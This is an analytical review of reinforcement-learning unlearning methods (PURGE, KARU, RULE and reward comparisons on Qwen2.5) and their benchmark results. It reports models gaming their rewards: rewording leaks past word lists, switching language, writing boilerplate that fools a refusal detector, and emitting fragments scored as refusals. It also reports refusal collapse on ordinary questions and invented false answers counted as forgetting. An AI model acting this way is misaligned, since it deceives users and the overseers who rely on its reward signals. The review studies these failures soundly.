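The main experiment used Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. PURGE lowered the forget score from 0.483 to 0.428 on fill-in-the-blank probes, from 0.523 to 0.422 on questions and from 0.601 to 0.481 on adversarial probes. Scores on neighbouring knowledge changed by less than two percentage points. Negative preference optimisation lowered the forget score much further, to 0.296 on fill-in-the-blank probes and 0.257 on questions, but its scores on neighbouring knowledge fell by seven to eight points. Zaradoukas and colleagues attribute its stronger forgetting to a training set with 22 times as many tokens per target as PURGE's.

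The abstract reports 11% unlearning effectiveness and 98% of the original utility, but the paper gives no formula for either number. In the results table, the three forget scores fell by 5.5, 10.1 and 12.0 points, an average of 9.2, and their total fell by 17%. The 11% matches both the relative fall on fill-in-the-blank probes alone and the average fall in points on the other two. The utility figure is easier to reproduce, since the scores for general ability, reasoning, truthfulness and factuality add up to 1.839 before training and 1.812 after, a ratio of 98.5%.

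On a second benchmark, TOFU, PURGE preserved the model's utility, but this is less impressive because the model forgot little. In TOFU, a model first learns about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. The forget-quality score approaches 1 as the model more closely resembles one that never saw those authors. PURGE scored about $10^{-19}$, compared with about $10^{-22}$ before unlearning and $10^{-6}$ for the best method. Its utility was 0.5990, almost exactly the original 0.5992.

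The published sample answers show what replaced the forbidden words on RWKU.

| Question | Original model | After PURGE |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen King's first published novel | *Carrie* | *The Sun Also Rises* |
| Pen name of the author of *The Stand* | Richard Bachman | Stephen King |
| Marie Osmond's debut single | "Paper Roses" | "Paper Rosie" |
| Cindy Crawford's university | Northwestern University | University of Texas at Austin |

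Zaradoukas and colleagues present these as more accurate responses, although the original answers are correct and the new ones are false. *The Sun Also Rises* is by Ernest Hemingway. The answer about the pen name is wrong but reveals who wrote *The Stand*. An exact search for "Paper Roses" would miss "Paper Rosie", but anyone who knows the song would recognise it.

All four answers would lower or eliminate word overlap with the reference, so each would count as forgetting on the benchmark. For a person invoking a right to deletion, a model that invents facts about them could be worse than one that declines to answer.

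### Grading the penalty

In July 2026, Zaradoukas and colleagues addressed another weakness of the binary reward, which is that it does not distinguish between an answer with one listed item and an answer with ten. Their *Beyond Binary Rewards* tests two alternatives. The exponential reward is

$$\varphi_{\exp}(y)=e^{-c(y)/\tau}$$

where $c(y)$ is the total number of times that listed items occur in the answer. The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the reward falls. At $\tau=0.5$, which worked best of the six values they tried, one mention leaves a reward of 0.135 and two leave 0.018.

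The other reward weights the items by importance, using PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages by their links. It connects each listed item to the items most similar in meaning. An imaginary walker then follows these links, returning to the target's name 15% of the time, and items that the walker visits often get high weights. If $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$, the reward is

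$$\varphi_{\mathrm{PR}}(y)=\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_{j\,\in\,y}w_j\Big)$$

where the sum covers each listed item in the answer once, so repeating an item costs nothing extra. The table compares the three rewards, using weights of 0.9 for a central item and 0.1 for a peripheral one, as in the paper.

| Answer | Binary | Exponential, $\tau=0.5$ | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful general answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
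| Refusal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invented fact, no listed items | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reworded leak, no listed items | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two peripheral items | 0 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Two central items | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

An answer that mentions no listed items gets a reward of 1 under both the exponential reward ($e^0=1$) and the PageRank reward ($1-0=1$). Grading therefore ranks the answers that contain listed items and leaves all the others tied. The KL-regularised optimum still keeps those tied answers in the same proportions relative to each other as the reference policy does.

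A graded reward can still speed up learning, because it provides a signal when every answer in a group contains a listed item. Suppose four answers contain one, two, three and four mentions. Under the binary reward they all score 0, so the reward has no effect. Under the exponential reward with $\tau=0.5$, their advantages are +1.72, −0.37, −0.65 and −0.69, so training reinforces the answer with one mention, which will often be short.

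The benefit shrinks as training succeeds. If every answer in a group contains either no mentions or exactly one, the binary and exponential rewards give identical advantages, because GRPO divides out the size of the difference. If no answer contains a mention, none of the three rewards gives a signal. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also sketches a proof that the exponential reward needs a number of steps proportional to $\tau^2$. That would favour a very small $\tau$, but $\tau=0.1$ produced weak forgetting in the experiments.

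### Results on 20 targets

Zaradoukas and colleagues trained Phi-3-Mini on 20 targets, for up to 1,500 steps each, and tested several ways of assigning the PageRank weights. The version in the table below passes the raw scores through a softmax, which spreads the weight more evenly. It had the lowest forget scores of any reward they tested.

| | Forget: blanks | Forget: questions | Forget: adversarial | Neighbour: blanks | Neighbour: questions |
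|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.657 | 0.539 | 0.629 | 0.604 | 0.537 |
| Binary (PURGE) | 0.372 | 0.365 | 0.408 | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| Exponential | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.417 | 0.474 | 0.495 |
| PageRank, softmax | 0.346 | 0.350 | 0.390 | 0.473 | 0.498 |

The threefold saving in training steps came from PageRank with softmax, which had reduced the average forget score by 37.1% by step 500. The binary reward took until step 1,500 to achieve the same reduction. At step 100, PageRank with softmax had reduced the score by 25.2% and the binary reward by 13.3%. The exponential reward finished slightly behind the binary one on all three forget probes, although the abstract describes both graded rewards as consistently better. These final differences are small compared with the standard deviation across targets, which was mostly between 0.14 and 0.22.

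PURGE forgot much more here than in January, even though Zaradoukas and colleagues used the same model and the earlier default settings. Its fill-in-the-blank forget score fell by 28.5 points, compared with 5.5 in January. The neighbour score on the same kind of probe fell by almost 15 points, whereas in January it had risen slightly. The original model's scores also differ between the two papers, so only comparisons within each paper are safe.

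The fluency score rises from 33.8 for the original model to about 132 for every trained model, although the text describes all utility scores as stable to within 0.014. The paper does not explain the jump, so these scores are not evidence that fluency improved or worsened.

The choice of weights can create loopholes. One version, PageRank-Linear, ranks the items and spaces their weights evenly from 1 down to 0. Under this formula, the lowest-ranked item has zero weight, so an answer can mention it any number of times and still score 1. With the 61 items on the Stephen King list, mentioning the next-lowest item lowers the score by only about 0.017. This loophole covers just one peripheral item, and PageRank-Linear produced about as much forgetting as the binary reward. Another version puts all the weight on the top-ranked item, so mentioning any other item carries no penalty. It produced the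 weakest forgetting of the PageRank versions, with a fill-in-the-blank score of 0.467.

Too much weight on one item causes a different problem. In the basic PageRank reward, the target's name can have a weight of 1, so any answer containing the name scores 0 regardless of what else it reveals. If every answer in a group names the target, the signal disappears, just as under the binary reward. Softmax weights add up to 1 across the whole list, so an answer scores 0 only if it mentions everything on the list. This may be one reason the softmax version worked best.

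### KARU: scoring single tokens

The graded rewards still give every token in an answer the same advantage. Knowledge Association Reinforcement Unlearning (KARU), the method in *What Should LLMs Forget*, instead targets the point where the model states a fact. In "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", only *Carrie* conveys the knowledge the model is supposed to forget.

Such knowledge tokens made up about 9% of the original Llama 3 8B model's answers to forget questions on RWKU, and 4% after refusal tuning. When the reward applies to the whole answer, one knowledge token receives 5% of the training signal in a 20-token answer and 1% in a 100-token answer. This dilution adds noise but does not necessarily push the model in the wrong direction, because harmless words also occur in high-scoring answers, and the increases and decreases in their probability partly cancel over many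 samples. The paper's measurements support this. After training with RULE, which scores whole answers, the model's predictions had shifted about three times as much at knowledge tokens as elsewhere (KL divergences of 0.77 and 0.25). With KARU, the figures were 1.13 and 0.22.

KARU's token reward comes from an ideal that compares the current model with one retrained without the forgotten data:

$$r^*(v)=-\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{\text{retrained}}(v)}$$

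A token $v$ gets a negative reward if the current model is more likely to write it than the retrained model would be. Since no retrained model is available, KARU uses only the reward's expected sign. On forget questions, knowledge tokens get −1, tokens in stock refusal phrases get +1, and all others get 0. On retain questions, knowledge tokens get +1 and refusal tokens get −1. A program that recognises names finds the knowledge tokens in advance, so KARU still relies on a list. A reworded leak that avoids the listed tokens gets 0, as does a useful general answer.

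When an answer repeats the target's name from the question, KARU counts the name as refusal text and gives each of its tokens +1. If this rule is applied literally and each word is one token, the answer about *Carrie* gets +2 for "Stephen King" and −1 for the title, so the leak gets a positive total. Training still makes the title less likely, because each token's signal includes only the rewards from that position onwards. A longer refusal can also get a larger total, although KARU's published sample answers are short.

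The second component, logits flattening, makes the model's predictions at knowledge tokens less certain. The average entropy of these predictions, a measure of uncertainty, was 3.96 for 50 invented facts and 1.42 for real ones. KARU therefore adds a term that raises the entropy, so that probability taken from *Carrie* does not move to one closely related title. But a model with a flat distribution over titles may still write one of them, which would produce an invented fact.

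The third component, adaptive neighbourhood sampling, protects related knowledge. Unlearning tends to reduce performance most on retain questions whose internal representations are close to those of the forget questions, so KARU includes these retain questions more often in training.

The ablations add these components one at a time to RULE on Llama 3 8B. The table gives results for GRPO and for PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO is based on. Scores are averages on a scale of 0 to 100.

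| Training | GRPO: forget | GRPO: neighbour | PPO: forget | PPO: neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULE | 32.5 | 71.9 | 30.3 | 61.4 |
| + token reward | 25.6 | 70.4 | 27.7 | 63.9 |
| + logits flattening | 22.1 | 65.3 | 24.0 | 61.6 |
| + neighbourhood sampling | 22.6 | 71.1 | 23.7 | 67.7 |

The token reward accounts for most of the extra forgetting under GRPO, while neighbourhood sampling restores related knowledge lost through flattening. Under PPO, the token reward alone worsened the adversarial score from 34.2 to 39.0, and adding flattening lowered it to 26.8.

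These word-overlap scores do not measure whether the model's replies became refusals, false answers or useful general ones. Neither does KARU's fluency score, which is based on general instructions rather than forget questions. The paper's only direct evidence is two sample replies, both refusals. Asked about Stephen King's birthplace, the KARU model replied, "That is not something I was designed to know about Stephen King." Asked about Confucius, it falsely claimed that it had not been trained on information about him. Human raters gave both replies the maximum score of 5.

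## Four rewards compared in one experiment on Qwen2.5 models

In August 2026, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez tested what models write in place of the forbidden words. They trained the same models with four rewards, kept the rest of the GRPO pipeline fixed, and had a separate language model label the answers. Depending on the reward, the models mostly refused, kept leaking, or wrote useful answers about the broader topic. Some of these outcomes had almost identical forget scores on RWKU.

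### The set-up

The ten targets, all from RWKU, are the actors Marlon Brando and Bruce Lee, the singer Jennifer Lopez, the tennis player Serena Williams, the novelist Tom Clancy, the painter Vincent van Gogh, the politician Tony Blair, the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, and the thinkers Confucius and Karl Marx. Balbastre and colleagues chose them from the people with the most test questions, favouring variety because singers dominated the top of that ranking. They fixed the list before looking at any comparison between rewards. The models are the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (0.5B to 7B below). Training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adjusts a smaller set of added ones, and each run lasted at most 150 steps.

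For each person, the researchers held back 60 questions, a fifth of the total, for an audit after training. The logged examples are long and open-ended, such as a request to explain how Brando's method acting influenced the film industry, with examples of his performances.

Runs began either from the original model (a cold start) or from a model first trained on answers that move from the target to a broader category (a warm start). For example, a question about Bruce Lee gets an answer about martial arts. The instructions for writing these answers required four to six sentences that did not refuse, mention the target or give facts about it.

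### The four rewards

Let $F$ be 1 if an answer contains no listed word or phrase, and 0 otherwise. Let $P$ be the probability, according to an automatic detector, that the answer is a refusal, and let $N=1-P$. Three of the rewards are then

$$R_0=F,\qquad R_1=0.4F+0.6NF,\qquad R_4=P$$

R0 is PURGE's disclosure penalty, with the word lists that Zaradoukas and colleagues released. R1 adds a bonus for not refusing. R4 pays for refusals and ignores disclosure, and Balbastre and colleagues included it as a contrast, not as a serious candidate. (There is no R3.)

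The refusal detector comes from garak, a toolkit for finding security weaknesses in language models. It is a small classifier trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples to separate refusals from other replies. One misread reply distorts the results of a security scan only slightly, but in reinforcement learning it can earn a high reward, and the model then writes more replies like it.

R1 multiplies $N$ by $F$, so an answer with a listed word scores 0 however willing it sounds. Under $0.4F+0.6N$, an answer that named the target outright would get 0.6, while a refusal with no listed word would get only 0.4.

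Balbastre and colleagues round $N$ to two decimals to keep GRPO from turning meaningless fluctuations in the detector's output into advantages. Rounding only partly prevents this. If seven clean answers have $N=0.99$ and an eighth has $N=0.98$, the eighth's reward is only 0.006 lower, but its advantage is still about −2.5.

R2 depends on a language model's judgement. The garak detector first screens out refusals, which get 0. GPT-5.4-nano then answers five yes-or-no questions about each remaining answer, and a program uses the first line that applies in the following list.

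| Judge's finding | R2 reward |
|---|---|
| Reveals target-specific information | 0 |
| Is organised around the target | 0.1 |
| Uses degenerate avoidance but is useful | 0.2 |
| Uses degenerate avoidance and is not useful | 0 |
| Is not useful | 0.4 |
| Is useful but not about the broader topic | 0.6 |
| Is useful and about the broader topic | 1 |

Under the instructions, a leak is anything that helps answer the question about the target, even without the name or the exact words, and the judge must assume a leak when in doubt. A reworded leak that gets the maximum score under R0 and R1 should therefore get 0 under R2. Degenerate avoidance covers apologies, policy boilerplate, filler, incoherent text and made-up aliases.

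Because of the order of the checks, an answer that leaks information gets no partial credit for being useful. The intermediate scores help GRPO rank answers before the model has found a fully acceptable one, but they also reward some odd behaviour. For example, a useful answer on an unrelated subject gets 0.6. A dull answer gets 0.4 if the judge considers it unhelpful and 0 if the judge considers it filler, though the two are hard to tell apart. None of the five questions is about whether the answer is true.

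### The same eight answers under each reward

Suppose a group contains five answers that name the target, two plain refusals, and one piece of policy boilerplate that the detector misclassifies as a cooperative reply. Under R1, the answers that name the target get 0 each, the refusals 0.4 each, and the boilerplate 1. The mean is 0.225 and the population standard deviation is 0.338. The table shows the advantages under R1 and the other rewards.

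| Answers in the group | R0 | R1 | R2 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five leaks | −0.77 | −0.67 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Two refusals | +1.29 | +0.52 | 0 | +1.73 |
| One piece of boilerplate | +1.29 | +2.29 | 0 | −0.58 |

R1 is meant to discourage refusals, but here it reinforces them because they score above the group's average. This continues until the average reward rises above 0.4. In a later group of two refusals and six boilerplate responses, each refusal would get an advantage of −1.73 and each boilerplate response +0.58.

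The training logs are consistent with this sequence. In the 0.5B and 1.5B models, and in the warm-started 3B model, answers under R1 first became shorter and then longer again. Balbastre and colleagues attribute the early shortening to the word list, which favours short, evasive answers, and the later lengthening to the refusal term. A model can also get stuck along the way. If all eight answers are plain refusals, each gets a reward of 0.4, every advantage is zero, and R1 provides no training signal.

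R2 provides no signal for the group in the table, since all eight answers score 0. If a useful answer about the broader topic replaced one of the leaks, R2 would give it an advantage of +2.65 and all the others −0.38. R1 would give both that answer and the boilerplate +1.59. When the model produces a desired answer, R2, unlike R1, therefore favours it over a reply that merely evades the detector.

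### What the models wrote after training

For the audit, each trained model answered the 60 held-out questions once, at temperature 0, which means always choosing the most likely next token. GPT-5.6-luna then applied six yes-or-no labels to every answer:

- lexical leakage, if the answer mentions the target by name, alias, misspelling or translation
- semantic leakage, if it reveals information specific to the target
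- prompt helpfulness, if it usefully answers the question as asked
- broad-topic helpfulness, if it gives useful information about the wider subject without relying on facts about the target
- refusal, if it declines, claims ignorance, avoids the topic or talks about AI policy instead
- language drift, if it switches out of English

The first version of the paper used five labels for this audit, and the revised version added a sixth, broad-topic helpfulness. All rates are medians across the target people. Before training, median semantic leakage was 100% at every model size.

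These are the results of the six-label audit for the warm-started 7B models.

| Reward | Semantic leakage | Broad-topic helpfulness | Refusal or avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 50.0% | 95.8% | 18.3% |
| R1 | 36.7% | 97.5% | 45.8% |
| R2 | at most 3.3% | at least 98% | 51% to 86% for the middle half of the people |
| R4 | 6.7% | 9.2% | about 95% |

With R0, the outcome varied with model size. The two smallest models ended in refusal collapse, while the larger models leaked instead. In the five-label audit, the two smallest refused or avoided 98% and 99% of the held-out questions, compared with 67% for the 3B model and 42% for the 7B model.

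A likely reason is that the models differed in how readily they refused before GRPO began. After the warm start alone, the refusal rates were 41%, 10%, 8% and 0% from the smallest model to the largest, so the smaller models had more refusals for the disclosure penalty to amplify. This cannot fully explain the result, because the original models refused almost none of the questions at temperature 0, yet training with R0 from a cold start also made the two smallest refuse everything. At the higher temperature used in training, they may have produced occasional refusals, which would have been enough for GRPO to reinforce.

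The 50% leakage at 7B probably has two causes, reward hacking and incomplete learning. Balbastre and colleagues also labelled 320 answers per run, sampled near the end of training. The 7B model under R0 named the target in a median of 8% of these answers but leaked information in 19%, so some answers revealed the knowledge without the name. But for a quarter of the people, the model still named the target in 44% of answers or more. In those runs, R0 had not finished suppressing the name when training stopped, so part of the leakage may reflect incomplete learning instead of reward hacking.

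In the small models, R1 reduced refusals and increased leaks. In the five-label audit of the 1.5B models, replacing R0 with R1 lowered the refusal rate from 99% to 38% and raised semantic leakage from 1% to 37%. In the six-label audit, R1's leakage ranged from 31% to 58% across the four sizes. This is unsurprising because R1 gives a reworded leak 1 and a refusal 0.4. An answer can also evade an English word list by switching languages. In samples from the end of training, the 0.5B model trained with R1 switched out of English in 15% of answers. The paper does not establish whether it did so because switching earned more reward.

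With R2, at least 98% of answers at all four model sizes gave useful information on the broader topic, and no more than 3.3% revealed target-specific information. R4 produced refusals, as intended. Although R4 contains no disclosure penalty, its 7B model leaked far less than the models trained with R0 or R1, because refusals seldom include facts. It still mentioned the target in 41% of its answers, since a refusal can easily name the person it declines to discuss.

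### How far the labels can be trusted

At 7B, R0, R1 and R2 score almost the same on broad-topic helpfulness. Half of the R0 answers leaked and 96% were labelled useful on the broader topic, so many must have received both labels. The definition of broad-topic helpfulness should have prevented this, so the judge evidently applied it loosely. The case for R2 at this size therefore depends on its low leakage, and the usefulness labels show that it did not achieve this by refusing everything.

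The refusal label has the opposite problem. An answer about martial arts in general avoids a question about Bruce Lee, so it can count as both a refusal and a useful broader answer. Refusal rates under R2 stayed high after the sixth label was available, although the first version of the paper had suggested that they might be high because the five-label audit had no other category for such answers. However, the median refusal rate under R2 was at most 3% among answers sampled near the end of training, which were also labelled using the six categories. Those answers came from different questions and were sampled at a higher temperature, and the results do not show which difference matters.

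The figures also depend on the audit. R1's leakage at 0.5B was 69% in the five-label audit, higher than at any model size in the six-label audit. GPT-5.6-luna did not supply the training reward, so R2's good results do not come simply from being trained and tested with the same judge. But both judges are GPT-5 models and may make the same errors. The audit's definitions of a leak and a useful broader answer are also close to R2's, and no other reward's training criteria were as similar to the audit's.

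Each combination of person, model size, reward and starting point ran with a single random seed. The spread around a median therefore shows how much the people differ, but is little help in estimating how much the result would change if the same run were repeated. This matters little for a gap as wide as 37% against 3%, but more for the difference between R0 and R1 at 7B, where leakage for the middle half of the people ranged from 14% to 62% under R0 and from 15% to 49% under R1.

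### Three logged exploits

The Karl Marx reply about an "Edict on Maintaining Internet Information Security" came from a 1.5B model trained with R1 from a cold start. The reply mentions only "specific individuals or historical events", so it doesn't name Marx, and the refusal detector doesn't flag it. R1 requires nothing more for a reward close to 1. R2 adds a safeguard, because its judge is explicitly told to mark policy boilerplate as degenerate avoidance. If the judge followed that instruction, this reply would get 0.

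Such behaviour was common in the cold-started R1 runs. The median refusal rate for the 0.5B and 1.5B models was 100% in the five-label audit, which counts policy talk as refusal. Some of these models may have learned to evade the detector, as the Marx reply did, while others may have got stuck on plain refusals, which earned a reward of 0.4. The audit gives both the same label, and both are cases of refusal collapse under a reward meant to prevent refusals.

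A warm-started 7B model under R4 produced "This method is transformative", the fragment about Brando's acting that the detector accepted as a refusal. This does not seem to be a rare accident. Even with a broad definition of refusal, GPT-5.6-luna counted only half of the answers that the 7B models under R4 produced near the end of training as refusals. Unlike an honest refusal, a terse fragment also does not let the user know that the model is withholding anything.

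The logged example for R2 is a partial success. The user asked which martial art Bruce Lee created and how his influence extended into entertainment. The warm-started 7B model wrote a general paragraph about martial arts, using taekwondo as its example, and another about martial arts in film. The response revealed nothing about Lee and earned the full reward of 1. But it included *The Last Samurai*, a 2003 film about sword-fighting warriors, among films featuring karate, and listed *The Karate Kid* twice. The logged text stops mid-sentence.

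These flaws follow from what the rubric leaves out. An answer can count as useful if it is concrete, coherent, educational or practical, and false details can be all of these. The rubric probably also discourages the model from saying briefly that it will not discuss Lee, because the detector or the judge could treat this as a refusal. A user who receives an essay on taekwondo after asking about Lee may conclude that the model misunderstood. For many deployments, a sentence of explanation followed by the general answer would be better, but R2 has no category for such a response.

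### Why RWKU scores do not separate these outcomes

Because RWKU scores only word overlap, it gives the same forget score to any answer without the reference words. When Jin and colleagues introduced the benchmark, they read the outputs of their Llama 3 models and found that refusal tuning, and a prompt telling the model to act as though it had forgotten, mostly led to refusals. Gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and a preference-training method that rewarded invented descriptions of the target tended to produce wrong answers. The two refusing models had overall forget scores of 12.8 and 33.1, and the three giving wrong answers had scores of 26.2, 41.9 and 41.9. These ranges overlap, so the scores alone can't show whether a model refuses or gives wrong answers.

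The same thing happened with the four rewards. The table shows the change in RWKU scores and the results of the five-label audit for the warm-started 3B models. All RWKU scores except fluency are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward | RWKU forget | RWKU neighbour | RWKU fluency | Audit: semantic leakage | Audit: refusal or avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | −0.316 | −0.073 | −0.077 | 38% | 67% |
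| R1 | −0.217 | −0.057 | +0.023 | 47% | 31% |
| R2 | −0.218 | −0.100 | +0.076 | 7% | 85% |
| R4 | −0.261 | −0.129 | −0.915 | 0% | 100% |

R1 and R2 have the same forget score, but the R1 model leaked about seven times as often as the R2 model on the held-out questions. R0 has the best forget score of the four, although more than a third of its audited answers revealed target-specific information.

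Fluency is more informative. RWKU computes it from the variety of two- and three-word sequences in replies to general instructions, so short or repetitive replies score low. R4 lowered fluency at every model size, by as much as 3.3 for the 0.5B model, while R2 never changed it by more than about 0.1. Because these instructions are unrelated to the target, the drop suggests that brief refusals spread to unrelated requests.

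Factuality, by contrast, rose by 0.098 for the 3B model under R4 and was almost unchanged under R2. Jin and colleagues saw the same combination after refusal tuning, with factuality rising from 53.5 to 59.3 and fluency falling from 705.8 to 588.1. Learning to refuse is unlikely to have taught either model new facts. The factuality score increases with overlap with a short reference answer and decreases with surplus words, so a terser style can raise it. Balbastre and colleagues also suspect that shorter, more conservative answers explain the increase.

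For some people, the forget score did not change even though the audit showed less leakage or more refusal. Balbastre and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the particular RWKU probes, but the R4 results suggest a less favourable explanation. Under R4, the 1.5B model refused every held-out question for the median person, yet its forget score fell by only 0.024, compared with 0.163 under R2. If it had also refused the RWKU probes, its score should have fallen at least as far as under R2, so it was probably still giving the correct words in many cases.

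RWKU uses fill-in-the-blank and short factual questions, including some with adversarial wording, while GRPO training used longer, more open questions. Refusals learned on one format may not carry over to another. The refusal-tuned Llama model, for example, declined direct questions but still completed sentences. In such a case, RWKU has detected a real leak that the audit missed because the audit covers only one style of question. However, RWKU cannot show what replaced the forbidden answer.

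Neither test gives much evidence of how far forgetting spreads beyond the target. All four rewards applied only to questions about the target and had no retain term, so they did not protect answers about related people. The KL penalty was the only part of the objective that discouraged changes elsewhere. Neighbour scores for the 3B models fell by 0.057 to 0.129, and the warm start alone had already lowered them by 0.032. R2's drop of 0.100 was larger than R0's or R1's. The audit had no questions about neighbours, so it is unknown whether a model that has learned to answer questions about Bruce Lee with general remarks would do the same for Jackie Chan.

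### Cold starts and warm starts

From a cold start, R2 usually failed before showing any of these behaviours. Balbastre and colleagues count a run as "learned" if it passes their early check for groups with differing rewards. R2 passed for five of the ten people at 0.5B, two at 1.5B, one at 3B and none at 7B.

Although larger models are better at writing useful general answers, they also answered questions about the target more consistently. Their groups often contained eight direct answers, which all score 0, whereas the small models strayed from direct answers often enough to give GRPO different scores to compare. The other rewards passed the check for all ten people at 0.5B and 1.5B. For the 3B and 7B models, the paper's results tables list no cold-started runs with R0, R1 or R4, so a simpler reward did not solve the problem for the larger models.

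Passing the check also did not mean that a run had learned the intended behaviour. The single 3B run that passed with R2 still leaked on every held-out question. The five 0.5B runs had a median semantic leakage of 12%, but they mentioned the target in every answer, and the judge labelled every answer a refusal or avoidance. R2 has no word list and gives a little credit to several kinds of unsatisfactory answer, so these runs may have settled on answers that earn one of the lower scores.

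The warm start made all four rewards trainable at every size but did little unlearning by itself. In the five-label audit, models given only this supervised stage still leaked on 55% of the questions at 0.5B, 83% at 1.5B, 93% at 3B and 100% at 7B. The warm start helped by changing the range of answers the models sampled, so that GRPO could find useful general answers.

Policy support also affects what a model learns from a reward, not only how fast it learns. With R1, the cold-started 1.5B models refused or avoided every held-out question and leaked on none, at the median. The warm-started ones refused 38% and leaked on 37%. The reward formula, model and training questions were identical, so the difference came from the answers the models could already produce when training began.

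This complicates the comparison between rewards, because the warm start favoured R2 over R4. Balbastre and colleagues stopped the supervised stage once more than 10% of the model's sampled answers earned a full score under R2. At that rate, more than half of all groups of eight contain such an answer, so every R2 run began with regular examples of the behaviour it was meant to reinforce. R4 began from a model whose supervised training had discouraged refusals. The training code includes a rule for stopping the warm start based on refusals, but the comparison did not use it.

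The bias does not account for the failures of R0 and R1. A useful general answer without listed words earns the maximum under both, so those runs had access to the same good examples at the start. Most of the small R0 models still ended in refusals, and R1 kept leaking, because neither reward ranks the good examples above all the bad ones. The warm start may, however, exaggerate how dependable R2 would be elsewhere. Someone using R2 on a new kind of knowledge would first have to write suitable general answers and train the model until it produced them fairly often. The cold-start results give little reason to expect R2 to work without that step.

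## RULE: rewarding refusal on one set of questions and answers on another

Zhang and colleagues published RULE (Reinforcement UnLEarning) in June 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS that year. Like R4, it rewards refusal on forget questions. A second branch of the reward favours ordinary answers to boundary questions, which adds the protection for related questions that the four rewards in the Qwen2.5 experiment lacked.

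### The two branches

For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,\mathbb{I}[y\in\mathcal{P}_{\text{refuse}}]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{I}[k(x)\subset y], & x\in\text{forget set}\\[4pt]\beta\,\mathbb{I}[y\notin\mathcal{P}_{\text{refuse}}]+(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{I}[\text{ROUGE-L}(y,y^{\text{gold}})>\tau], & x\in\text{boundary set}\end{cases}$$

Each $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise. $\mathcal{P}_{\text{refuse}}$ is a list of refusal patterns such as "I don't know", $k(x)$ is the target's name, and $y^{\text{gold}}$ is a reference answer. The paper gives no value for the overlap threshold $\tau$. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, so every answer gets a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1.

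On forget questions, half of the reward is for refusing and half is for naming the target. Zhang and colleagues included the naming reward to make the model aware of what it was refusing to discuss. The table compares this reward with PURGE's forbidden-word reward for the question "What was Stephen King's first published novel?", assuming that the patterns recognise every refusal.

| Answer | RULE | Forbidden-word reward |
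|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't discuss Stephen King." | 1 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Stephen King's first novel was *Carrie*." | 0.5 | 0 |
| "*The Sun Also Rises*." | 0 | 1 |
| "Many novelists first sell short stories to magazines." | 0 | 1 |

The best answer under RULE scores zero under the forbidden-word reward because it contains the target's name. A model trained with one method would therefore appear to fail when judged by the other. RULE also gives a direct leak 0.5 and a harmless general answer 0. No term in its formula penalises disclosure, so training suppresses leaks only because a refusal that names the target scores higher.

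On boundary questions, a cooperative answer that resembles the reference earns 1, a cooperative answer that doesn't earns 0.5, and a refusal normally earns 0. Suppose the two sets are equally large. A model that refuses every question and names the person each time averages 0.5. A model that has unlearned nothing, and answers every question correctly in full sentences, averages 0.75. The combined reward is therefore lower for refusal collapse than for no unlearning, whereas under the forbidden-word reward a model that refuses everything can earn the maximum. GRPO compares only answers to the same question, so it never compares these averages directly. The two branches affect each other through the model's shared parameters. An update that encourages refusal on a question about King also makes refusal more likely on a similar question about someone else, and the boundary branch counteracts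 this by rewarding cooperative answers over refusals.

### Refusal warm-up and entity replacement

Without a warm start, the forget branch has little to reinforce. If all eight sampled answers state the fact and name King, each earns 0.5 and every advantage is zero. Zhang and colleagues call their warm-up rejection steering. They took generic refusals from the TOFU benchmark and had GPT-4o-mini insert the target's name, turning "I'm not certain about that" into "I'm not certain about Stephen King." The warm-up taught the model to give this kind of reply, which earns the full reward.

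To make a boundary question, GPT-4o-mini replaced King with someone such as J.K. Rowling and kept the style, structure and length of the original. The two questions differ in little except the name, so the model being trained cannot tell them apart by recognising that a question is about novelists or asks for a biographical fact.

The second stage ran for only 20 steps, with the warm-started model as the reference policy. This choice weakens the KL penalty's pull back towards disclosure on forget questions. But the warm-started model already refuses too many boundary questions, so the penalty also favours excessive refusal there. On four A100 GPUs, the warm-up took about two minutes per target and the reinforcement learning about 28.

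### Results on Llama 3 8B

Zhang and colleagues compared RULE with gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference model. They also ran RULE with PPO and with Reinforce++, another on-policy algorithm. The table gives some of their RWKU results. "Retain" is the average on neighbour probes, and "naturalness" is an automated rating of answers to forget questions.

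| Method | Forget (lower is better) | Naturalness | Retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 70.6 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 68.8 | 27.0 | 81.4 |
| NPO + KL penalty on retain data | 45.4 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| SimNPO | 40.1 | 30.5 | 76.5 |
| RULE warm-up only | 57.1 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| RULE, GRPO | 27.7 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
| RULE, PPO | 27.4 | 86.0 | 73.9 |
| RULE, Reinforce++ | 22.6 | 81.6 | 64.2 |

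With GRPO, the forget score fell from 76.9 to 27.7, far below every baseline. Part of this drop may come from the choice of training questions. After the warm-up, the model still scored 77.1 on fill-in-the-blank probes, compared with 43.0 on ordinary questions. According to the published data counts, the warm-up used 300 ordinary questions, while the second stage used 162 ordinary and 162 fill-in-the-blank questions. The later drop to 28.0 on fill-in-the-blank probes may therefore be partly due to training on the new format, as well as to reinforcement learning.

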